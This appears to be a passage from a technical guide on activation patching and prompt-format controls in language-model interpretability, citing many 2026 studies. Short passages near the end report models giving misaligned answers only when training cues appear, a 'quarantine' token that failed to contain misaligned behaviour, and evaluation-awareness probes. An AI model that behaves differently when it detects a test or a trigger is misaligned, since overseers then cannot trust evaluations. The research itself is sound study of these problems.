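The patch changes the answer to "Oslo" in four wordings but leaves it at "Rome" in the fifth. The mean recovery score of 0.75 hides this failure, because a patch that restored 0.75 in every wording would have the same mean. The standard deviation of 0.36 and the range from 0.10 to 0.95 show that recovery varies across wordings. Dividing the total effect by the total gap hides the failure even more. It gives 35.2/43, or 0.82, because the failing wording has the smallest gap and so gets the least weight.

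The model follows both rules with the fifth wording, so step 3 wouldn't have excluded it, and the failure is a finding that needs an explanation. When the question comes first, the model may apply the rule at a different layer or at tokens inside the text. Patching at other layers and named positions can test this. If the score rises to 0.9 four layers later, the colon still carries the rule and only the layer has changed.

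Testing a few more wordings gives limited reassurance. If one in five possible wordings fails, the probability that five chosen at random all succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. It takes 14 wordings to bring this probability below 5%. Researchers tend to write wordings that resemble each other, which makes a failure easier to miss than with random choice. Held-out wordings should therefore differ from the first set in structure, such as the order of the parts, as well as in vocabulary.

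### A cue that switches between two circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found 75 copying circuits that differed in their edges but seemed to do the same thing. To check whether their tests could detect two different mechanisms, they built a task in which a control token determines whether the model should copy or recall, and trained ten small transformers on it from scratch. Each had four layers with four attention heads.

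Every prompt has nine tokens: a start token, the cue, six different content tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Suppose the content is "k d m r t b" and the query is "m". Under the first cue, the model must find the earlier "m" and answer with the token after it, "r". Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give the token that a fixed table pairs with "m". The table never appears in the prompt, so the model must memorise it during training. The two versions of an example differ only in the cue token and have different right answers.

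Seven of the ten models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. Before extracting any circuit, the researchers ablated either all attention heads or all MLPs in the last three layers. In one model, ablating the attention heads reduced copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 and left recall at 1.00. Ablating the MLPs reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.20 and left copying at 0.99. Six of the seven models showed this kind of separation. The researchers excluded the seventh because its recall also depended on attention.

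Circuit extraction in the six remaining models gave a clear result:

| | Same cue, new sample | Different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | about 1.00 | 0.577 |

Two circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance. Accuracy compares only the two rules' answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Edges found for only one cue gave no benefit under the other. Their average transfer efficiency was −0.056, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 when only word frequency changed.

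So a single token can switch a model between different circuits while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The evidence comes from tiny models that the researchers trained for the purpose, keeping only those with separate routes. It shows that the tests work when the mechanisms differ, but not that a control token in a large language model would select separate circuits.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what these circuits contain. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the content and the query but kept the cue. The cue's activation is therefore the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so a circuit can leave out the edges that read it. The circuits show how the model carries out each rule. A researcher who wanted to find how it chooses between rules would keep the content and swap only the cue, as in the Oslo example.

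### Where to put a copied activation

In July 2026, *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* tested which token makes a good placeholder. The method takes an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital", combines its activations at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using learned weights, and writes the result over a placeholder's activation at layer 2 in a new prompt. That prompt continues with "Italy:", and the model should answer "Rome" even though the prompt doesn't contain the instruction.

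The placeholder is the Unicode replacement character, the symbol that software displays when it can't read a character. It is always a single token, exists in all the models tested and probably suggests no particular topic. When the researchers tried other placeholders, it was among the best, but only by a small margin. The position of the patch mattered more, and accuracy fell as they moved it away from the placeholder, towards either the start of the prompt or the answer. For a shared format, this suggests spending less effort on finding the perfect neutral symbol and more on making sure that the activation is patched in at the placeholder's position.

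The study brackets its results between two baselines. One leaves the placeholder unpatched, and the other gives the model the full instruction. Each familiar task had ten wordings for training and ten others for testing:

| | Familiar tasks, new wordings | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder without a patch | 34.0% | 18.5% |
| Placeholder with the patch | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Full instruction | 86.9% | 95.0% |
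| Share of the gap recovered | 97% | 58% |

The unpatched baseline matters because the model got a third of the familiar tasks right from the rest of the prompt alone. Without that baseline, the whole 85.4% would seem to come from the vector. The drop from 97% to 58% shows that success on new wordings doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. Results also varied a good deal between new tasks.

Another option may be to use a token already in the chat model's vocabulary. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) used one of the tokens that Llama's developer reserved for future use. They asked the model for the meaning of this token and began its reply with "The meaning of [token] is". They then overwrote the token with an activation from another run and let the model finish the sentence.

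They chose a reserved token so that its own meaning couldn't leak into the description, but concluded that the precaution was unnecessary. They overwrite the token before the first layer, so no layer processes the original. Its meaning would matter only if they patched later, after earlier layers had used it. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* patches at layer 2, so some influence is possible there, and a neutral placeholder is a sensible precaution.

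Even with a clean placeholder, the model may not be able to use an activation inserted there. Pepper and colleagues took activations from prompts about roughly 50,000 topics and checked whether the model's description identified the right topic. When they only rescaled the activation before inserting it, the top match was right about 1% of the time. With the same template and placeholder, a small trained transformation raised this to 94%. A failed patch at a placeholder is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information.

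The trained transformation needs its own control. It adds a constant vector to every activation, and for one type of input this constant accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the training measure. When Pepper and colleagues inserted the constant without any activation, the model still produced fluent, generic descriptions. A researcher should compare each result with this output before attributing it to the activation.

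### When steering can replace a prompt token

Adding a control token to the prompt and adding a steering vector to an existing token can have similar effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) shows when the two are exactly equivalent within an attention head.

When a head computes its output at some later token, it gives each earlier token j a positive weight a_j and averages their values v_j, the information it takes from each of them:

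output = sum of (a_j × v_j) / sum of a_j.

Let t be an existing token and p the added prompt token. Together they contribute a_t + a_p to the denominator and a_t v_t + a_p v_p to the numerator. Steering t can have the same effect without p if it gives t the new weight and value

a* = a_t + a_p,

v* = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p).

For instance, suppose t has weight 2 and value 1, the prompt token p has weight 1 and value 4, and the other tokens have a total weight of 3 and values of 0. The output is (2 + 4)/6 = 1. If we remove p and steer t to weight 3 and value 2, the output is still 6/6 = 1.

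One steering vector has to change both t's value and the attention t receives. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction changes the attention without changing the value. The researcher can then set the value first and use that direction to adjust the attention weight.

But the weights depend on the reading token. Another token might give t a weight of 1 and p a weight of 3. To match the prompt, the steered value would then have to be (1 + 12)/4 = 3.25, but it is still 2. The match carries over only to the set of reading tokens that preserve both the weight of p relative to t and the weight of the steered t relative to the original t. For all other reading tokens, Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most a constant times the distance from this set. A longer prompt usually adds more ratios to preserve, which makes the set smaller.

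A single control token should therefore be easier to imitate by steering than a ten-word instruction. However, a vector that imitates the control token in one wording of the prompt may fail in another, even if the researcher adds it at the same named position, because the new wording changes the activations of the tokens that attend to that position.

The theorem covers attention in a single layer, with the other activations held fixed, so it doesn't imply that a steered model will behave like a prompted one. Zhu and Zhu's measurements in real models fit the theory, with errors that grew with distance and generally with the number of prompt or steered tokens. They also compared steering throughout the reply with steering over a short span that starts at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, the short intervention often retained much of the control, in some cases with only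 one steered token, while doing less damage to the model's general abilities.

### Unrelated sources, random heads and the prompt alone

In the Oslo example, the source and target prompts contain the same false statement. At a late layer, the colon may already hold the answer "Oslo", so a patch could score well without carrying the rule. Using a source prompt about another country, as in Variengien and Winsor's experiments, distinguishes these cases. If the source prompt contains the false statement that the capital of Japan is Lima, the answer "Oslo" means that the patch carried the rule, and "Lima" means that it carried the source's answer.

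Wessel used a control of this kind in September 2026. The models had to complete a pattern of three words by repeating either the first word (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The source prompts had ten examples of the rule and the target prompts had one. Wessel patched the heads of a known circuit, and separately its induction heads, which carry the pattern forward to the unfinished example. In the matched condition, the source and target shared the same final example and query. In the other, they shared only the rule. As a further control, Wessel patched an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies for ABA:

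| | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Whole circuit, matched source | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Induction heads, matched source | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction heads, source with other words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Patching random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma and raised it by 7 in Llama, so the unpatched run alone would be a misleading baseline. The circuit's effect is far larger in all three models.

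Comparing the source with other words to the matched source shows how much of the effect depends on shared vocabulary. In Gemma, the source with other words produced (54.0 − 16.5)/(70.5 − 16.5), or 69%, of the matched effect. The figure is 52% in Qwen and 100% in Llama, where the induction heads seem to carry the rule independently of the words.

Wessel describes both comparisons as negative controls that the matched source must beat. That can't be right in general for the source with other words, because the equal scores in Llama are evidence for an abstract rule, not against the circuit. A source that shares the rule tests what the heads carry, but testing whether the rule matters requires a source with a different rule. Wessel also ran this test, using Gemma prompts that contained no examples. Given the same unfinished pattern, the patched model repeated the first word in 56% of cases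 when the source followed ABA, and the second word in 73% when it followed ABB. Without a patch, the figures were 1% and 8%.

The groups in an experiment may also differ in some obvious feature of the text, which a prompt-only baseline can detect. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, May 2026) patched GPT-2 small on the indirect object task with several kinds of corrupted prompt, then trained classifiers to identify the kind of corruption from the patching results. For the first pair of corruptions, a classifier that used the raw patching results was always right, while those that used compressed versions ranged from chance to perfect. But a classifier that used only six surface features of the prompts was also always right, because the two kinds of prompt contained the names a different number of times.

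When Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri chose a pair of corruptions with equal name counts, the prompt-only classifier's accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance, but the raw patching results were still enough to identify the corruption every time. The patching results therefore contain information beyond the name counts. They may still reflect other features of the text, such as its length, since the examples plotted in the paper have 11 tokens for one corruption and 10 for the other.

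Comparisons across tasks are harder to balance because different tasks use different words, so a classifier can often recognise the group without any information about the model. In a test with four groups of prompts, where chance is 25%, the prompt-only classifier scored 50% when the groups came from two tasks. When prompts from a third task replaced one group, it scored 76%, the same as the classifier that used the raw patching results.

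The corresponding test for a shared token format is to remove the code from each prompt and try to predict the rule from the remaining text. If every fact appears under both rules in every wording, a classifier can't do better than 50%. A higher score means something else in the prompt reveals the rule, perhaps because the researcher discarded more examples under one rule than under the other.

### Fixing the prompt pairs in advance

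Two research groups that use the same tokens and controls can still get different results if each chooses its own corrupted prompts. MIB, which Mueller and colleagues designed to compare interpretability methods, removes this choice. It covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a set of alternative versions, called counterfactual inputs, and a fixed rule matches versions to prompts. For a multiple-choice question, one version may change the letters of the options and another the order of the options.

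The indirect object task shows why this is necessary. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name. A circuit for one task may not suit the other.

MIB also makes it harder to tune a method to the test. All names in its indirect object task are single tokens in every model tested, and the arithmetic problems use six wordings. A private test set for the indirect object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, and the benchmark scores submitted circuits on the private prompts. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve by its area, so researchers can't improve a score by picking a favourable size.

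The benchmark's tasks don't share a layout. An indirect object prompt is an unfinished sentence, while a multiple-choice prompt has the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". But the benchmark's arrangement would suit an experiment on prompt formats. The researcher could publish the source and target prompts for each rule and wording, with the index of every named position, and keep some wordings private to test other groups' circuits and steering vectors.

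## What a shared format cannot fix

A shared token format makes results comparable. If two experiments patch the same named position, change the same thing in the prompt and score the same answers, a difference between their results is less likely to come from the measurement. But comparable results may still be weak evidence about prompts that lack the shared tokens. In the Oslo example, the recovery score of 0.9 at the colon of "Answer:" applies to prompts that end with that cue, and most questions people type don't end that way.

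*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to illustrate the limits of evidence from an intervention. If changing a layer's activation produces more refusals, the intervention works on the tested prompts. That doesn't show that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against a new kind of jailbreak.

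In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) criticise papers that support a causal claim with a high faithfulness score but don't state what else must be true for the claim to hold. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. With a shared format, an obvious assumption to test is that the model uses the information at the shared token.

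### A line break that most models don't use

In a rhyming couplet, the line break after the first line looks like a good shared position, since it comes after the word to be rhymed and before the model writes anything. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. They then copied activations from a run in which the line ended in "fear", either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". These are the results of patching all layers at once, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair:

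| | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect of the last word in Qwen3-32B peaked at 0.74. The line break had no measurable effect in any Qwen3 model from 0.6B to 32B. Five prompt pairs are too few to exclude a small effect, though, and the confidence intervals reach as high as 0.21.

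In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the first word of the new line. But most of the models don't seem to rely on the information at the line break, probably because later tokens can attend directly to "fright".

Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Around layer 30, patching the last word stops working and patching the line break starts to work, with a peak of 0.63 at layer 33. A study that patched only the line break would have missed the rhyme in every other model, and in Gemma too if it had patched at layer 20.

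The position also differs slightly between models, because the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma's keeps them separate. Tokenization alone can't explain the result in Gemma-3-27B, though, because the smaller Gemma models also have separate tokens and show no effect at the line break.

### A task spread over many tokens

Sometimes no single token is enough. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task, followed by a new input. The source prompts showed one task, such as writing a word in capitals, and the target prompts showed another, such as writing a word twice. A patch succeeded if the model performed the source's task on the target's input:

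| Positions replaced | Success |
|---|---|
| Last token of the examples, at any of the 28 layers | 0% |
| All tokens of the example inputs, layer 8 | 0% |
| All tokens of the example outputs, layer 8 | 94% |
| All tokens of the examples, layer 8 | 96% |

A probe at the last token of the examples identified the task perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but patching that token never changed which task the model performed. Patching ten of the roughly 19 output tokens succeeded only 10% of the time on average over three pairs of tasks. The model can still infer the target's task from the unpatched tokens.

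Patching more positions doesn't work reliably across tasks. The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks, capitals to repetition. Across all 56 pairs, replacing the example outputs worked 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Some of the failures may be alignment errors, because Cheng and Zhang averaged the source activations position by position over prompts whose words can take different numbers of tokens.

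The paper's title also overstates what the experiment shows. Cheng and Zhang tested three positions individually: the last token of the examples, a separator, and the first token of the new input. Their finding is compatible with Variengien and Winsor's earlier success at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model has already read both the examples and the new input.

The best remedy is to sweep positions and layers in every format before choosing a shared position, and to patch groups of positions as well as single ones. A score near zero at the shared token means little by itself. If patching a larger region changes the answer, the model uses the information elsewhere. If it doesn't, the source run may not contain the information, or the position map may be wrong.

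### The same sentence under different role labels

Fixed tokens can also change the behaviour under study. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and then told the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the step verbatim in a user message, a tool response or a system message that presented it as a memory. They counted how often the model explicitly called the step wrong.

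In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these roles raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition explains little of this increase, because repeating the step inside the model's reasoning added only 6.7 points in a separate control.

To separate the effect of a boundary from that of a role, Chen and colleagues tried a series of wrappers on 30 maths problems with Qwen2.5-72B:

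| Presentation of the wrong step | Explicitly corrected |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Repeated inside a meaningless XML tag | 40.0% |
| Repeated as a memory in a system message | 70.0% |

Even a meaningless tag has an effect, so a researcher can't assume that such a marker is neutral. The three wrappers without a role differ by only one or two problems out of 30, so their ranking isn't reliable. The last step adds 30 points, but it changes both the message's role and the word in the tag. In another control, a nonsense tag in a system message did worse than the memory tag, which suggests that the word matters as well.

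The effect of a role also differs between models. On the maths problems, presenting the claim as a tool's response added 46.7 points in GPT-4o but 3.3 in Llama-3.3-70B, and Gemma 3 has no tool role. Other fixed wording can change the effect too. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from the memory in 3.3% of cases. Adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised this to 70%.

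Chen and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't find the internal mechanism. They also counted only explicit corrections, although the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The results are still a warning for patching, because a wrapper shared by the source and target runs can determine how large the contrast between them is, even though it isn't part of that contrast.

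A researcher can check whether a result depends on the markers by repeating the experiment with a second set of markers and with none, keeping the text in the same role throughout. It is worth comparing the unpatched answers first, because if they change with the markers, the result depends partly on the markers.

### Behaviour that depends on the training tokens

The problem can get worse if researchers fine-tune a model on the shared format, for instance to teach it a control token. The new behaviour may then be much stronger when the fixed tokens are present than with varied prompts that lack them. The 2026 post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalisation.

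The post examines inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. The aim is for the model to show that trait only when asked, but to show everything else it learns whether or not the request is present. In one of seven set-ups, a model learned from playful replies in French, and every training prompt began with the same request for a playful response. Without the request, the model was less playful, as intended, but it also used less French. Fixed sentences unrelated to either trait could also suppress traits.

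When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the request instead of a single wording, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. Rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait in most of the other set-ups. Irrelevant sentences suppressed traits in most of the set-ups, but in one they made the traits generalise better. Each result comes from a single training run.

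According to the post, if the system prompt varies in training and is missing in testing, the chat template's special tokens around it can be enough to cause conditionalisation. Varying the prompt's wording while keeping those tokens fixed may therefore not prevent it.

A trained token can also fail to confine the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new "quarantine" token to keep the effects of training on risky advice from spreading. After that training, prompts that merely resembled the training prompt, such as one that told the assistant it was in quarantine mode, increased misaligned behaviour, which they had not done before. Replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the instruction often still produced the behaviour, though its strength varied widely between training runs.

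Testing without the token can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that gave no misaligned answers in standard tests but gave some when the prompt contained cues from their training.

The simplest precaution is to define the codes in the prompt instead of training the model to use them. If training is unavoidable, researchers can vary the wording and markers in the training data, and train a comparison model with an irrelevant fixed token. They should then test prompts with the token, prompts without it, and prompts that only resemble the training format.

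### Traces of training in unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change the activations on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran models, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with text about baking.

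The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to the activation differences identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without this access did so in 39%, even though it could send the models ten times as many prompts.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its error by always making baking-related words more likely. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the training texts in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

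The training texts shared a topic, not a set of fixed tokens, so the study doesn't show that training on a shared format leaves the same kind of trace. But it identifies a risk in comparing a marker's activations before and after training. Opening markers are usually among the first few tokens of a prompt, and a difference there may come from the topic of the training data. Comparing two prompts within the fine-tuned model avoids part of the problem, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels a constant shift.

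Mixing ordinary text into the training data reduced the traces considerably, even at one ordinary text for every ten training texts. In Llama 3.2 1B, that amount removed them almost entirely, but the model also learned less of what it was supposed to. Broad chat training left few traces or none, so the problem mainly affects models that researchers train for a single experiment.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

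Suppose patching attention head B raises a logit difference by 0.5. A researcher may want to use that number to describe a larger circuit, or the same circuit in another format, where an earlier head A behaves differently. This works only if B's effect stays the same when A changes.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test with four measurements. The researcher records the logit difference with neither head's output replaced, with each replaced alone and with both replaced. Here is an invented example:

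| | B's original output | B's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A's original output | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| A's replacement | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Replacing A adds 1.0 and replacing B adds 0.5. If the effects simply added up, replacing both would give 3.5. The four-point contrast is the departure from that sum:

T = both − A alone − B alone + neither = 5.0 − 3.0 − 2.5 + 2.0 = 1.5.

After A changes, replacing B adds 2.0, four times its original effect. If the last cell had been 3.5, T would have been 0 and replacing B would have had the same effect before and after A changed.

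Ordinary patching doesn't supply all four numbers in the table. When a researcher patches A, the model recomputes B, so the result mixes A's own effect with any change it causes in B. Getting the 3.0 requires holding B at its original output while replacing A, and getting the 5.0 requires fixing both outputs. Without these two runs, the researcher has to assume that the effects add.

Kadu and colleagues tested this on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. A was one of the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name, and B was one of the name movers. They tried 12 pairs of heads on three prompts and kept the 31 combinations that ran without error and whose readouts varied enough to measure. Averaged over many replacement outputs, the contrast in the median combination was 2.62% of B's typical effect. It could be larger for single replacements, where the median of the largest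 values was 17.4%. On 24 new prompts from eight other templates, the average contrast stayed below both limits they had set in advance.

B's effect therefore carried over well in this circuit, but the experiment fixes B's output, so it can't show whether A changes what B would normally write, which is A's supposed job. Kadu and colleagues also treat the whole result as exploratory because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit failed. In most of those heads, the contrast was too close to the calculation's rounding error.

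They also checked whether a model fitted to ordinary patching results could replace the two extra runs, and it could not. The fitted curves missed the measured contrast by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to one component and everything that bypasses it. Suppose the table's columns show whether the component has its corrupted or clean activation, and the rows show whether the rest of the model runs on the corrupted or clean prompt. Denoising then measures 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, while noising measures 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. The difference between the two results is the interaction, 1.5.

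The choice of corrupted prompt and the choice between noising and denoising can together change which components look important. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the attention head rankings from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. With unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

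size of the interaction ≤ change in the component × change in what bypasses it × maximum curvature.

Curvature here means how far the rest of the model's response is from linear. If it is zero, the effects of the two changes add exactly. If one prompt format doubles both changes and the curvature stays the same, the upper limit on the deviation from that sum becomes four times as large. Two formats that share a position can therefore still give different rankings, because the corrupted prompt may differ more from the clean one in one format than in the other.

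To limit this, a researcher can keep the corrupted prompt close to the clean one, run both noising and denoising, and measure the four-point contrast wherever an argument combines separate effects. A contrast measured in one format applies only to that format, so the researcher needs to repeat the measurement in each one.

### Why more examples don't replace new formats

A large sample reduces the error from choosing particular examples, but not the error from choosing a particular format. Suppose the true effect varies between formats with a standard deviation of s_f, and results within a format vary between examples with a standard deviation of s_e. With k randomly chosen formats and n examples in each, the standard error of the average effect is

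√(s_f²/k + s_e²/(kn)).

With s_f = 0.2 and s_e = 0.5, this gives:

| Formats | Examples in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.081 |

Spreading the original 100 examples over ten formats cuts the error by more than half, whereas using 10,000 examples in one format barely reduces it. A researcher with only one format can't estimate s_f, the variation between formats, so the usual confidence interval omits it and is far too narrow. Even if the average over formats is precise, the result in a new format would typically differ from it by about 0.2.

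A tiny change in format can make patching fail. Cheng and Zhang patched between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a full stop after the answer, and none of the patches worked in ten tests. With so few tests, the true success rate could be as high as 28%. Testing more examples without the full stop would not have revealed the problem.

A probe trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests could score almost 100% on held-out examples just by recognising the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* therefore skips that check and tests the probe directly on prompts in other formats. The researchers also matched the lengths of the two groups of prompts and removed giveaways such as "Answer:" fields from rewritten prompts.

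They tested their remedy, a second probe trained on both formats with balanced labels, less strictly. The test set was a random fifth of the same pooled data, so both formats had appeared in training. A good score there shows that the probe doesn't depend on the difference between those two formats, but not that it would work in a third.

A stricter version leaves out one whole format at a time. The researcher chooses the layer, position, steering strength and threshold using the remaining formats, tests those settings unchanged on the format left out, and repeats this for each format. The researcher should report the worst result beside the average.

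At least one of the held-out formats should lack the shared tokens, or the researcher can't tell whether the result holds outside the format they designed. That format may have no "Answer:" colon to patch, so the researcher has to choose an equivalent position in advance, such as the last token before the reply. If patching there fails, the model may work differently in that format, or the chosen position may be wrong. Patching each of the other positions can help distinguish these explanations, but a position chosen this way needs to be tested on another format.
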